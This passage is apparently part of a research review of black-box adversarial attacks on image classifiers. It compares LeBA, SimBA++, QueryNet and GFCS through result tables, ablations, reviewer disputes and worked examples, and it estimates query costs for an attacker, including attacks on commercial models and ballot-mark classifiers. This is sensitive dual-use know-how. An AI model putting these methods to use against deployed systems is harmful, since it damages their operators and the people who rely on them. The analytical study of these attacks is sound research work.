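| Inception-V3 | 874.5 | 725.2 | 295.7 | 243.8 | 18% |
| ResNet-50 | 873.9 | 717.0 | 187.3 | 178.7 | 5% |
| VGG-16 | 423.3 | 365.9 | 166.0 | 145.5 | 12% |
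| Inception-V4 | 1,149.8 | 946.2 | 420.2 | 347.4 | 17% |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 1,516.1 | 1,234.7 | 555.1 | 514.2 | 7% |

Most of the improvement came from adding TIMI. On Inception-V3, TIMI cut about 430 queries per image, and training the substitute cut another 52. Across the five targets, TIMI reduced the mean number of queries by 55% to 74%, and training reduced the remainder by 5% to 18%. Against three defended versions of Inception-V3, training reduced queries by about 16%.

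TIMI helps SimBA++ partly because many pictures then need almost no queries. On ResNet-50, TIMI alone fooled the target on 68.6% of pictures. If those pictures took two queries each in SimBA++, the others must have averaged about 590. SimBA+ averaged 717 over all pictures, including the easy ones, so TIMI probably helped on the harder pictures as well.

Yang and colleagues themselves call it unreasonable to leave failed attacks out of these means, and their appendix counts each failure as 10,000 queries.

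| Target | Success rate, SimBA++ → LeBA | Mean with failures, SimBA++ → LeBA | Saved by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 99.2% → 99.4% | 373.3 → 302.3 | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.9% → 99.9% | 197.1 → 188.5 | 4% |
| VGG-16 | 99.9% → 99.9% | 175.8 → 155.4 | 12% |
| Inception-V4 | 98.3% → 98.7% | 583.1 → 472.9 | 19% |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 95.8% → 96.6% | 951.8 → 836.7 | 12% |

At these success rates, a few pictures can determine the result, because each failure per 1,000 pictures adds ten queries to the mean. On Inception-ResNet-V2, LeBA succeeded on eight more pictures per 1,000 than SimBA++, which accounts for 80 of the 115 queries it saved on average.

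Yang and colleagues say that training helped even more in difficult cases, such as Inception-V4 and Inception-ResNet-V2. This is true of the number of queries saved when the mean includes failures, which was about 110 on Inception-V4 and 115 on Inception-ResNet-V2, compared with 71 on Inception-V3. But the percentage saved on Inception-V3 was as large as on Inception-V4 and larger than on Inception-ResNet-V2.

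### Which parts of the training matter

The paper also reports what happened on Inception-V3 when Yang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method.

| Version | Mean, successes only | Mean with failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training (SimBA++) | 295.7 | 373.3 | 99.2% |
| Extra network | 286.5 | 364.2 | 99.2% |
| Forward loss only | 276.8 | 335.1 | 99.4% |
| Backward loss only | 257.8 | 316.3 | 99.4% |
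| γ fixed at 1 | 250.4 | 338.1 | 99.1% |
| γ fixed at 3 | 248.3 | 326.4 | 99.2% |
| Full LeBA | 243.8 | 302.3 | 99.4% |

Among successful attacks, the backward loss alone achieved 73% of the full saving and the forward loss alone 36%, so matching gradients helped more than matching probabilities, at least with these settings. The paper doesn't give the forward loss's weight when it was used alone. If the weight stayed at 0.01, the substitute may have learned too slowly for a fair comparison.

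The extra network was a UNet, which takes an image-sized input and produces an image-sized output. Yang and colleagues froze the substitute and trained the UNet to correct its gradient. This avoided the second differentiation, since the UNet outputs the corrected gradient directly. But it saved only nine queries per successful attack, compared with 52 for HOGA. They concluded that a network starting from scratch can't easily learn a gradient. The substitute already has a useful gradient from its training on ImageNet, so HOGA only has to adjust it.

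The benefit of adjusting γ is less certain. Full LeBA beat the version with γ fixed at 1 by fewer than seven queries per successful attack. The gap grows to 36 queries when failures are included, but three more successes per thousand pictures account for 30 of those. In principle, adjusting γ could also let the substitute lower its backward loss by shrinking its gradients while γ shrank with them. Fixing γ prevents this but did slightly worse, so the problem doesn't seem to have arisen here.

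### Two weak results

Yang and colleagues' appendix lists the three runs separately, and on four of the five targets every LeBA run used fewer queries than every SimBA++ run. The exception is ResNet-50, where, with failures included, SimBA++ averaged 204.3, 192.6 and 194.4 queries and LeBA averaged 186.5, 195.4 and 179.8. LeBA's worst run used slightly more queries than two of the SimBA++ runs, even though it was the only one in which LeBA fooled the target on every picture. Three runs are too few to establish a difference this small. The gain may be low on ResNet-50 because the substitute belongs to the same family of networks, so its gradients needed less correction.

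The choice of substitute also matters. Yang and colleagues tried four of them against Inception-V3.

| Substitute | Mean, successes only, SimBA++ → LeBA | Mean with failures, SimBA++ → LeBA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 295.7 → 243.8 | 373.3 → 302.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 288.6 → 231.6 | 366.3 → 290.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 279.6 → 236.3 | 357.4 → 304.6 |
| VGG-16 | 336.6 → 337.8 | 462.2 → 424.8 |

With VGG-16, training slightly increased the mean number of queries for successful attacks. When failures are included, the mean fell by 37 queries, or 8%, entirely because LeBA's success rate was 0.4 percentage points higher, or four more pictures per thousand. These extra successes may have been difficult pictures that raised LeBA's mean, so comparing only successful attacks could slightly understate LeBA's performance.

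Yang and colleagues conclude that HOGA is "not sensitive" to the choice of substitute. Their table supports this for the three ResNets, which have similar architectures, but not for VGG-16. VGG-16 started out the worst of the four and improved the least with training, though one might expect the worst substitute to improve the most because it has the most to learn. A single example can't settle whether worse substitutes generally improve more or less.

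### The dispute over the size of the gain

In the published NeurIPS reviews of Yang and colleagues' paper, the four reviewers disagreed about how much the training was worth. One put its average saving at about 14% and called this marginal. The average in the published table is 12%, or 13% with failures included. This reviewer thought the paper mainly showed that combining SimBA with TIMI works well, and that this wasn't enough for a NeurIPS paper. The reviewer also objected that the training needs many inputs to be worthwhile, and kept a score of 4 out of 10 after reading the authors' reply.

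Another reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper liked the idea of updating the substitute, wrote that it could "dramatically reduce the number of queries", and raised the score to 6. A third called the paper a "bag of tricks" but thought its strong results would make it a useful baseline. The meta-reviewer weighed the four opinions and similarly found that the results outweighed the weaknesses.

The first reviewer's view of what training adds is closer to the published numbers. "Dramatically" fairly describes the fall from 874.5 queries to 243.8 on Inception-V3, but most of that fall came from TIMI. Still, "marginal" understates the results on Inception-V3 and Inception-V4, where training saved nearly a fifth of the queries and the runs didn't overlap. Yang and colleagues emphasise that training improved on SimBA++, which had already beaten most earlier attacks. That counts in training's favour,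 because TIMI had already dealt with the easy images.

A simpler change to the attack saved over half as many queries as training did. When Yang and colleagues raised the number of TIMI steps from 10 to 15, LeBA's mean query count on Inception-V3, including failures, fell from 302.3 to 261.7. The added steps need no extra queries because they run on the substitute. Yang and colleagues say they didn't tune these settings heavily, and they report the change only for LeBA. If SimBA++ benefits as much or more, some of the savings credited to training could be achieved without it.

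The size of the gain also depends on whether it is measured by the mean or the median. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, argue that means are unsuitable because a few very long attacks dominate them. In their tests, the median fell from 59 queries with SimBA++ to 27 with LeBA on Inception-V3, and from 30 to 8 on VGG-16. These reductions are much larger than those in the means, but they exclude the queries LeBA had used to train on 1,000 other images. The median is also unusually sensitive here because TIMI fools these targets almost at once on about half the images. The median therefore falls near the point where query counts begin to climb, and a small improvement in transfer can change it substantially. Lord and colleagues have no LeBA result for ResNet-50 because LeBA's code crashed on that model.

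At the $2.40 per thousand queries that Ilyas and colleagues cited, training would have saved an attacker about $170 over the 1,000 pictures on Inception-V3 and about $21 on ResNet-50. The paper doesn't report computing time, but the query counts allow a rough estimate. LeBA sent about 302,000 queries to Inception-V3, nearly all from the pixel search, so the substitute went through about 12,000 updates of 24 trials each, or about 290,000 training examples. That is less than a quarter of one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures, though each update takes more computation than usual because of the second differentiation. Anyone who can already run TIMI on such a network therefore has enough computing power for the training.

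LeBA used the full 10,000 queries on each of the six or so pictures where it failed. Together, these pictures supplied about a fifth of the training data, while pictures on which TIMI fooled the target at once supplied none. Limiting how many trials each picture can add to the buffer might improve the attack, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

Yang and colleagues published results only for untargeted attacks. One reviewer of their paper said that the authors had added targeted results in their reply, but the published appendix doesn't include any. The reviewer who called the gain marginal also pointed out that the substitutes and targets were similar networks trained on the same dataset. An attacker may have no ready-made substitute for a real target, such as a system that detects advertisements.

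## Building the substitute from the attack's own queries

The reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper who raised the example of advertisement detection thought that substitutes are scarce for real tasks in general. The reviewer conceded that an attacker could collect pictures and train a network from scratch, but said that researchers who study substitutes rarely do this.

*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) studies attacks on models that classify the marks in ballot bubbles. For each target model, the researchers trained a substitute on 2,000 pictures of bubbles and 30,000 synthetic pictures that they made by querying the target. That is a large number of queries for an attacker who wants to alter only a few ballots.

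QueryNet, which Chen and colleagues posted in 2021 and revised in 2023, comes closest to meeting the objection. Its substitutes start with random weights and are trained only on the target's outputs. Nearly every query is also an attempt to fool the target, so the attacker doesn't use queries on a separate training stage.

### One round of QueryNet

The attacker first queries the target with all the original pictures and trains several substitutes, normally three, on the answers. The attack then proceeds in rounds, and each picture that hasn't yet fooled the target gets one query per round:

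1. Each substitute makes a candidate from the current version of the picture, using one large step along its own gradient. A random-search method called Square+ makes another candidate without using a gradient.
2. Every substitute scores every candidate.
3. The attacker sends the target only the candidate with the best combined score, and keeps it if it lowers the target's margin loss.
4. The attacker adds the queried picture and the target's scores to the training set, then retrains the substitutes on random samples from all past queries.

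The second step costs no queries. If xᵢ is the candidate from attacker i, y is the true class and L is the margin loss, the selection rule is:

choose the i that minimises Σⱼ wⱼ L(Sⱼ(xᵢ), y)

Here Sⱼ(xᵢ) is substitute j's output for the candidate, and wⱼ is that substitute's weight. A low total means the substitutes predict that the candidate will fool the target.

Retraining minimises the squared difference between each substitute's outputs and the target's outputs T(x), added up over the substitutes:

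training loss = Σⱼ ‖Sⱼ(x) − T(x)‖²

This resembles LeBA's forward loss, except that it covers every class. QueryNet has no backward loss, so nothing in its training compares gradients directly.

Retraining also changes the architecture of each substitute. Chen and colleagues use PC-DARTS, a method that learns which operations to include in a network while training its weights. They use one part of the query data to train the weights and another to guide the choice of architecture. They reason that a substitute without earlier training needs more freedom to approximate an unknown target.

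### Three candidates and two substitutes

Suppose the picture shows a cat and the target's margin loss is currently 0.35. The two substitutes begin with equal weights of 1 and give three candidates the following margin losses. The last column shows the totals using the weights after the round.

| Candidate | Substitute 1 | Substitute 2 | Total, weights 1 and 1 | Total, weights 0.8 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
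| A, made on substitute 1 | −0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.28 |
| B, made on substitute 2 | −0.10 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.24 |
| C, made by Square+ | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The attacker sends B, and the target returns 0.50 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.15 for fox. The target still classifies B as a cat, but the margin between cat and dog has fallen to 0.15, so the attacker starts the next round from B.

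Both substitutes wrongly predicted that B would succeed. If substitute 1 had predicted 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, its squared error would be 0.10² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.035. If substitute 2 had predicted 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10, its squared error would be 0.155, so it would contribute more to the training loss.

The attacker also updates the weights. A substitute's new weight is the share of its chosen candidates that lowered the target's loss. If 40 of 50 candidates from substitute 1 and 12 of 30 from substitute 2 lowered the loss, the weights become 0.8 and 0.4. With those weights, the attacker would have sent A instead.

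This weighting measures how well a substitute generates candidates, but the selection rule uses it to set how much the substitute's evaluations of other candidates count. A substitute could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

### Why good gradients are not enough

Making candidates requires gradient similarity between the substitute and the target, because the attack uses the substitute's gradients to find changes to the image that will increase the target's loss. When the attack chooses among candidates, it uses the substitute's predictions to estimate the target's, so it needs prediction similarity.

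Chen and colleagues argue that a substitute can match the target's answers without producing adversarial examples that transfer to it, or the reverse. Transfer attacks often fail even when the two models give similar answers to ordinary pictures. For the opposite case, they cite DaST, an earlier attack whose substitute classified pictures very inaccurately but produced adversarial examples that transferred well. An attacker with such a substitute could make good candidates but would have to query the target to find the best one.

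High accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't guarantee that a substitute's predictions will match its target's. In *What Should They Look Like?*, Moraffah, Xiao and Liu examined substitutes that several attacks had trained through queries. The substitutes had accuracies from 60% to more than 90%, but agreed with their targets less than 20% of the time.

If the target is accurate, the accuracy and agreement figures can't both come from the same ordinary pictures. If a substitute is right on 60% of pictures and the target on 90%, both are right on at least half of them, so they agree at least half the time. The agreement rate presumably comes from other pictures, perhaps altered ones. If so, it's the more relevant figure for QueryNet, whose substitutes have to classify altered pictures.

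Moraffah and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that the number of examples needed to copy a random deep network can grow exponentially with its depth. QueryNet's filter only has to rank a few altered versions of pictures that the target has already scored, which requires much less than an exact copy.

In a run against an MNIST classifier, Chen and colleagues measured prediction similarity as agreement on past queries, and gradient similarity as the rate at which the substitutes' adversarial examples fooled the target. Both rose quickly over the first few rounds, so matching outputs also improved the gradients, at least in this case. However, they scaled the transfer curve so that its highest point was 1, so it doesn't show how high the transfer rate rose.

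### Results on small images and ImageNet

The experiments covered eleven targets, including two commercial models from Baidu's EasyDL platform. Chen and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on all 10,000 test pictures from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 from ImageNet, with at most 10,000 queries per picture. They didn't use the targets' training data for QueryNet's main results. They sent only pictures in the usual 8-bit format, in which pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Many earlier experiments had sent finer values that an online service might not accept.

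The table gives the mean number of queries per successful attack for Square Attack, which uses no substitute, and for QueryNet. The L2 limit was 3 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet. The L-infinity limit was 0.3 for MNIST, 16/255 (about 0.06) for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet.

| Target | L2, Square Attack → QueryNet | L-infinity, Square Attack → QueryNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, WideResNet-10 | 192.0 → 5.3 | 50.2 → 3.9 |
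| MNIST, pre-activation ResNet | 411.7 → 18.6 | 13.9 → 7.6 |
| MNIST, DenseNet-40 | 184.3 → 5.9 | 46.2 → 5.0 |
| MNIST, commercial | 31.6 → 21.5 | 3.4 → 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 70.0 → 9.5 | 53.1 → 16.0 |
| CIFAR-10, GDAS | 40.4 → 5.8 | 15.6 → 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet-272 | 106.2 → 24.3 | 56.4 → 28.3 |
| CIFAR-10, commercial | 28.1 → 14.4 | 23.7 → 16.0 |
| ImageNet, Inception-V3 | 528.7 → 518.6 | 132.1 → 123.0 |
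| ImageNet, ResNeXt-101 | 630.6 → 481.8 | 82.3 → 79.8 |
| ImageNet, MNASNet | 442.8 → 280.1 | 26.8 → 24.0 |

Chen and colleagues say that QueryNet cuts queries by 45% to 97% compared with Square Attack, which is correct for the six non-commercial MNIST and CIFAR-10 targets. The reduction was 29% to 49% on the commercial models and 2% to 37% on ImageNet.

The large gain on MNIST remains when failed attacks are counted. Against WideResNet-10 under the L2 limit, Square Attack left the target with 3.8% accuracy and QueryNet left it with 0.5%. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the mean query counts become about 567 for Square Attack and 56 for QueryNet, still a tenfold difference. Both attacks had almost no failures on the CIFAR-10 version of this target.

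The ImageNet results don't show whether continued refinement helps. Searching for architectures on such large pictures took too much computation, so Chen and colleagues trained the substitutes once and never updated them. The substitutes were also trained on only 1,000 pictures. The small gains may mean that 1,000 answers are too few to build a useful ImageNet substitute.

A ready-made substitute worked much better there. When Chen and colleagues used three networks pretrained on ImageNet as substitutes, QueryNet needed 43% to 72% fewer queries than Square Attack. On Inception-V3 under the L2 limit, it averaged 263.5 queries, compared with 518.6 with self-built substitutes. An attacker who can download a good substitute is therefore better off using it, and QueryNet's main results matter most to attackers who can't.

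The commercial tests come closest to that situation in the paper, because Chen and colleagues knew nothing about how the platform had built its networks. But the tasks were still MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a system that detects advertisements might have different classes and fewer available pictures. QueryNet also needs the target to return scores, not just labels. It therefore answers the reviewer's objection only when the attacker has many suitable pictures and can get those scores.

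### Separating filtering, retraining and architecture search

Chen and colleagues removed parts of QueryNet in tests on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28. The first version with substitutes used three standard networks, DenseNet-121, DenseNet-169 and ResNet-50, and retrained their weights but not their architectures. It already included filtering. The next version added Square+, and full QueryNet added the architecture search. These are mean queries per successful attack:

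| Distance limit | Square Attack | Standard substitutes | With Square+ | With architecture search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 1 | 807.5 | 778.6 | 762.0 | 554.2 |
| L2, 2 | 194.6 | 168.2 | 155.8 | 26.8 |
| L2, 3 | 70.0 | 44.0 | 42.7 | 9.5 |
| L2, 5 | 17.5 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 365.6 | 336.0 | 323.5 | 210.0 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 53.1 | 35.3 | 33.6 | 16.0 |

Square+ made the smallest difference. It uses earlier queries to estimate how quickly the target's loss can change, and redraws any random alteration to the picture that seems too small to help. At an L2 limit of 3, this saved 1.3 queries per picture, while the standard substitutes saved 26 and the architecture search saved another 33.

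The architecture search contributed even more at a limit of 2, where it accounted for 129 of the 168 queries saved. But the searched substitutes were also much shallower than the standard ones, with only six, eight and ten layers, and smaller networks may simply learn faster from a few thousand answers. Testing a small network with a fixed architecture would show whether the attacker needs to keep changing the architecture.

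Another experiment roughly indicates how much filtering adds. At an L2 limit of 3, QueryNet averaged 12.65 queries over five runs with one searched substitute, 8.76 with three, and 7.56 with five. Square Attack averaged 70.0, so one substitute achieved about 94% of the saving that three did. The proportion was the same at the L-infinity limit of 16/255.

With a single substitute, QueryNet can still select between the substitute's candidate and one from Square+. It will probably select the substitute's nearly every time, because that candidate was made to lower the same loss used to compare the two. If so, most of QueryNet's gain comes from using a substitute to make good candidates. Comparing candidates from several substitutes helps, but much less than Chen and colleagues' emphasis on filtering suggests.

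Every version with substitutes kept training them, so the results don't show how well the substitutes would have done if the attacker had frozen them after the first round of training. Freezing them before the attack would be pointless because they start with random weights. A fair control would train them on the target model's outputs for the original images, freeze them, and run the rest of QueryNet unchanged.

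The retraining also stops partway through the attack. QueryNet tracks how often candidates from each source lower the target's loss, and switches to random search when the substitutes' candidates succeed less often. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 example, the attack used the substitutes only until round four, and used Square Attack alone from about round seven. QueryNet's advantage was smallest when images needed many queries. It saved 31% of queries at an L2 limit of 1, compared with 86% at a limit of 3.

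The CIFAR-10 results still help explain why the hybrid attack of Suya and colleagues damaged its substitutes on the same dataset. In an example from Chen and colleagues' QueryNet paper, two rounds on 9,500 images produce 18,500 training pairs. That is only about two per image, so the data stays varied. QueryNet's success with such data fits Suya and colleagues' guess that training on near-copies of the same images damaged their substitutes. It doesn't prove the guess, because QueryNet also trains on full scores instead of labels and doesn't start with a pretrained substitute that could be damaged.

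### Retraining only after a failure

QueryNet retrains its substitutes after every round, even when they performed well. An attacker could save computing time by retraining a substitute only when its suggestions stop working.

Moraffah and Liu (2022), in *Query-Efficient Target-Agnostic Black-Box Attack*, take this approach with a substitute designed to adapt to any target. Their network takes an image and outputs directions in which to change it, rather than a class label. The attacker tries those directions and fine-tunes the network only when they fail to produce an adversarial example. The training data comes from the target's answers in the region where the directions failed, so it covers the behaviour that the network has got wrong.

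An earlier attack of this type updated its substitute more regularly. In *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, Ma, Chen and Yong (2021) trained a general substitute, called Simulator, to imitate unfamiliar targets. Once fine-tuned on an attack's first queries, Simulator could replace the target for some later ones. According to Chen and colleagues, preparing it takes more than 72 GPU-hours before the first query. Updating the substitute only after a failure reduces fine-tuning during an attack, but the attacker must still prepare a general substitute in advance.

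Moraffah and Liu report that their attack reduced queries by "several order of magnitudes" compared with the best earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. If this means a factor of 1,000, it's hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' comparison, in which most untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 averaged fewer than 1,000 queries. A thousandfold reduction would leave less than one query per picture. The claim is more plausible if the baselines used very large numbers of queries for fine-tuning, or if it refers to targeted attacks.

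Training only on failures means the attacker updates the substitute less often, which lowers the risk of bad data damaging it. But the training data then comes only from difficult images, so the substitute may get worse on the ones it already handled well. Measuring transfer on a separate set of easy images after each update would reveal this.

In *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks*, Moraffah and Liu (2024) move away from adapting a substitute to each picture. They class their own 2022 attack among those that need queries for every picture, which they argue limits its practical use. Their newer attack queries the target only while training a generator, a network that produces pictures close to the target's class boundaries. The attacker then searches the generator's output for a picture close enough to the original to count as an adversarial example. Attacking more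 pictures takes no further training queries, but the attacker can no longer correct the generator when it fails on one of them.

### Newer attacks and the missing control

Recent attacks still adapt to the target's answers, but few experiments show how much this contributes. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) describes an extension that repeatedly queries the target for labels to bring a substitute closer to it. This extension improved on the paper's transfer attack by 5.1% overall. The transfer attack doesn't learn from the target, so the comparison gives some evidence of the value of retraining, but the query-based version also uses specially generated images, which may account for part of the gain.

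Song, Go and Jung (2026) tested two older attacks in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*. Both attacks adapt a generator of adversarial changes rather than a substitute classifier. CGAttack keeps some of the generator's learned weights and updates the rest using the target's outputs. MCGAttack first trains the generator across several substitutes so it can adapt to a new target faster. With at most 100 queries per image, MCGAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 82.62% of images, compared with 43.99% for CGAttack. MCGAttack's successful attacks averaged 4.16 queries.

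On five newer types of network, however, MCGAttack's success rate was only 21% to 49%. Its earlier training may have suited ResNet-50 unusually well, and 100 queries may be too few to adapt it to a very different target. Song and colleagues' own attack, which trains no substitute, had a higher success rate on every target. But it can change a picture's background or weather, so it can alter images far more than an attack limited to small pixel changes. Song and colleagues didn't run either generator with its weights frozen.

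In the most useful control, Chen and colleagues reran LeBA and its frozen version, SimBA++, against ResNet-50 on 8-bit ImageNet pictures. In the last column of the table, each picture on which the attack failed counts as 10,000 queries.

| Picture format | L-infinity limit | Accuracy left, SimBA++ → LeBA | Mean, successes only | Mean with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 16/255 | 4.0% → 1.1% | 140.6 → 120.6 | 589 → 244 |
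| 8-bit | 16/255 | 29.0% → 11.9% | 405.3 → 538.8 | 3,570 → 1,820 |
| 32-bit | 32/255 | 0.6% → 0.1% | 42.3 → 33.2 | 110 → 45 |
| 8-bit | 32/255 | 5.1% → 0.6% | 124.2 → 84.2 | 697 → 152 |

With failures included, training saved 49% to 78% of the queries. It saved only 4% against ResNet-50 in Yang and colleagues' own tests, where the frozen attack almost never failed and training had little to improve. The frozen attack failed more often under Chen and colleagues' limits, and training made many of those failed attacks succeed. In the second row, training more than halved the target's remaining accuracy, although the mean query count for successful attacks rose, probably because the additional successes were on difficult pictures.

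The 8-bit format hurt both attacks, presumably because rounding removed some of the small changes that their pixel searches rely on. Rounding can also distort the differences between nearly identical pictures that LeBA learns from, but LeBA's training still helped. These results come from one reproduction that used a different distance measure, so the exact reduction in queries may not hold elsewhere.

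## The case for leaving the substitute unchanged

LeBA's training helped most in tests where SimBA++, the same attack with a frozen substitute, often failed. A better search might also have prevented those failures. An attacker can use the target's outputs to choose which direction to try next, or which image to attack next, without changing the substitute's weights. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, for example, only changes how much each fixed substitute contributes to the attack.

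A substitute trained on ImageNet has already learned from 1.28 million pictures, and the near-copies that one attack produces can add little to that. Mistakes also do less harm when the substitute stays fixed. If a search tries a bad direction, the attacker can see the error in the target's scores after a query or two and try another. Retraining on bad data, however, can spoil every later candidate, as it did on CIFAR-10 in the hybrid attack of Suya and colleagues. An attacker who never trains can also use several large networks at once, since computing their gradients takes far less work than retraining them.

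### GFCS: the loss gradient first, random mixtures second

Lord and colleagues make this case with GFCS (Gradient First, Coimage Second), an attack whose pseudocode is only 18 lines long. It needs one or more frozen substitutes and the target's scores:

1. Pick a substitute that the attack hasn't yet tried on the current picture. Compute the gradient of its margin loss and scale it to length 1.
2. Move the picture two units along this gradient, pull it back inside the distance limit if necessary, and query the target. If the target's loss doesn't improve, try the opposite direction.
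3. If no substitute's gradient works, pick a substitute at random and give each of its class scores a random weight between −1 and 1. Compute the gradient of the weighted sum, scale it to length 1 and try it in both directions. Repeat with new weights until the target's loss improves.
4. After any improvement, return to step 1 with every substitute available again.

GFCS uses the target's scores even in the first step, to choose the rival class in the margin loss. If the target ranks "dog" second and the substitute ranks "fox" second, the attacker uses the substitute's gradient towards "dog".

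Suppose an image has two pixel values and the substitute's class scores have gradients of (0.5, 0.1) for cat, (−0.3, 0.2) for dog and (0.1, −0.6) for fox. The gradient that favours dog over cat is the dog gradient minus the cat gradient, (−0.8, 0.1). If steps in both directions along this gradient fail, the attacker might draw weights of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.9 for the three class gradients, which give a mixture of (0.46, −0.57). This mixture points in a very different direction but still uses only changes that the substitute responds to.

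A network's "coimage" is the set of input directions that affect its output when the network is approximated by a linear function. A picture for Inception-V3 has 268,203 pixel values, but the network has only 1,000 class scores, so at most 1,000 independent directions affect the scores in this approximation. A random direction in the full space lies almost entirely among the other 267,203, which have no effect. If the target responds to roughly the same features as the substitute, GFCS's fallback of searching the substitute's coimage avoids most of this ineffective movement. According to Lord and colleagues, this explains GFCS's large advantage over the method in a 2020 preprint by Ma, Cheng and colleagues, which also tried substitute gradients first but fell back on random directions in the full space.

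### The comparison with LeBA

Lord and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 2,000 ImageNet images per target model, using ResNet-152 as the substitute and allowing at most 10,000 queries per image. The table gives median queries, with success rates in brackets. SimBA-ODS is the random-mixture fallback run on its own, here with the same step length as GFCS.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-V3 |
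|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA++ | 30 (100%) | 5 (100%) | 59 (99.4%) |
| LeBA | 8 (100%) | crashed | 27 (99.45%) |
| SimBA-ODS | 15 (99.65%) | 11 (99.90%) | 36 (98.50%) |
| GFCS | 6 (99.90%) | 4 (99.85%) | 18 (98.60%) |

Training the substitute cut SimBA++'s median number of queries by 73% on VGG-16 and 54% on Inception-V3, but GFCS, which does no training, had a lower median on both than LeBA, the trained version of SimBA++. LeBA's medians also exclude the queries used to train its substitute on 1,000 other images.

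LeBA has the higher success rates. On Inception-V3, GFCS failed on 28 of the 2,000 pictures and LeBA on about 11. A few failures barely change a median, but they can raise a mean considerably. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, failures alone add 140 queries per picture to GFCS's mean and 55 to LeBA's. That 85-query difference is much larger than the nine-query difference between their medians. Lord and colleagues don't report means, so LeBA's mean on Inception-V3 may be lower than GFCS's, at least before counting LeBA's training queries.

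Most of GFCS's failures come from its fallback, SimBA-ODS. Lord and colleagues suggest ODS-RGF as a more elaborate fallback, which succeeded on 99.95% of the Inception-V3 images when used alone. They left it out to keep the algorithm simple and didn't test the combination.

Differences in tuning may also have affected the result. Lord and colleagues chose GFCS's step length on a separate set of images but ran LeBA with its default settings, although Yang and colleagues had already found better ones. Such settings matter a great deal in these attacks. Lengthening SimBA-ODS's step from its original 0.2 to 2 cut its median on Inception-V3 from 275 queries to 36, an 87% reduction, which is proportionally larger than the one LeBA's training achieved.

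The longer step probably helps because an attack moving in a straight line would reach the distance limit on these pictures, 16.37, in about eight steps of 2 but would need more than eighty steps of 0.2. Lord and colleagues take this as evidence that earlier attacks used transfer too cautiously.

They also replaced LeBA's unusual image preprocessing with the standard method, and added resizing for any substitute whose input size differed from the target's. Both changes were meant to make the comparison fairer, but as a result the LeBA results come from a modified version of the published attack.

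Even with perfect tuning, the comparison wouldn't isolate the value of training, because GFCS and LeBA use different searches. A better test would run GFCS twice, once with the original ResNet-152 and once with the version LeBA had trained. If GFCS needed fewer queries with the trained version, an attacker could benefit from both the better search and the training. Lord and colleagues didn't run this test, so their result supports only the narrower claim that a better search can save more queries than training saves in a weaker search.

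### How often the frozen gradient is enough

For many of the images in these tests, the attack needed fewer than ten queries, nearly all of which used the substitute's loss gradient. When GFCS had to fall back on random mixtures, it typically used about ten times as many queries on them as on the loss gradient, but most of the untargeted attacks used this fallback little or not at all.

Lord and colleagues also tested GFCS without its fallback, and it succeeded on 75.90% of images against ResNet-50, 58.55% against VGG-16 and 38.25% against Inception-V3. This is a strict test, because the attack has nothing else to try once the gradient fails in both directions. Still, the Inception-V3 result doesn't fit their claim that transfer "typically succeeds", at least for an attacker whose only substitute is ResNet-152.

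Using four substitutes instead of one made a large difference. When VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2 replaced ResNet-152, the loss gradients alone succeeded on 98.65% of images against VGG-16, 96.50% against ResNet-50 and 80.20% against Inception-V3. On Inception-V3, the median query count of full GFCS fell from 18 to 9, and its success rate rose to 99.40%, almost the same as LeBA's. LeBA accepts only one substitute, so an attacker with several ready-made networks would have to choose between using them all with GFCS and training one with LeBA.

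GFCS relied more on its fallback in targeted attacks. In a test on 1,000 images with four substitutes and randomly chosen target classes, it still used far fewer queries than SimBA-ODS, but it needed random mixtures to succeed on more than half of the images. The test did not include LeBA because Yang and colleagues had not released code for targeted attacks.

GFCS was also the most efficient of the attacks compared in two smaller tests, one on an Inception-V3 network hardened by adversarial training and one on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with a frozen ResNet-20 as the substitute for the much deeper ResNet-110. But all of these substitutes had learned the same task as their targets, and Lord and colleagues leave open whether some networks differ enough to make the attack fail. When they tightened the distance limit to 5 on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, GFCS still succeeded fastest on the easy images,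 but with one substitute its final success rate was slightly below that of some competitors.

Lord and colleagues tested whether a fixed list of good directions could replace the substitute and save computing time. They collected many adversarial examples and extracted the patterns that best summarised them. A SimBA search along these patterns did better than one along single pixels, but no better than one along low-frequency waves. GFCS needed far fewer queries than any of these searches. The substitute's advantage therefore seems to come from recomputing its gradient for each picture, which even a frozen network can do.

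### What an almost orthogonal gradient is worth

Suya and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about gradients when they considered using local gradients to guide the query search in their hybrid attack. They ran white-box attacks on their MNIST and CIFAR-10 local models, saved the intermediate images, and compared the local and target gradients on them. The gradients were almost orthogonal, so they dropped the idea. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) had reported the same for several ImageNet networks.

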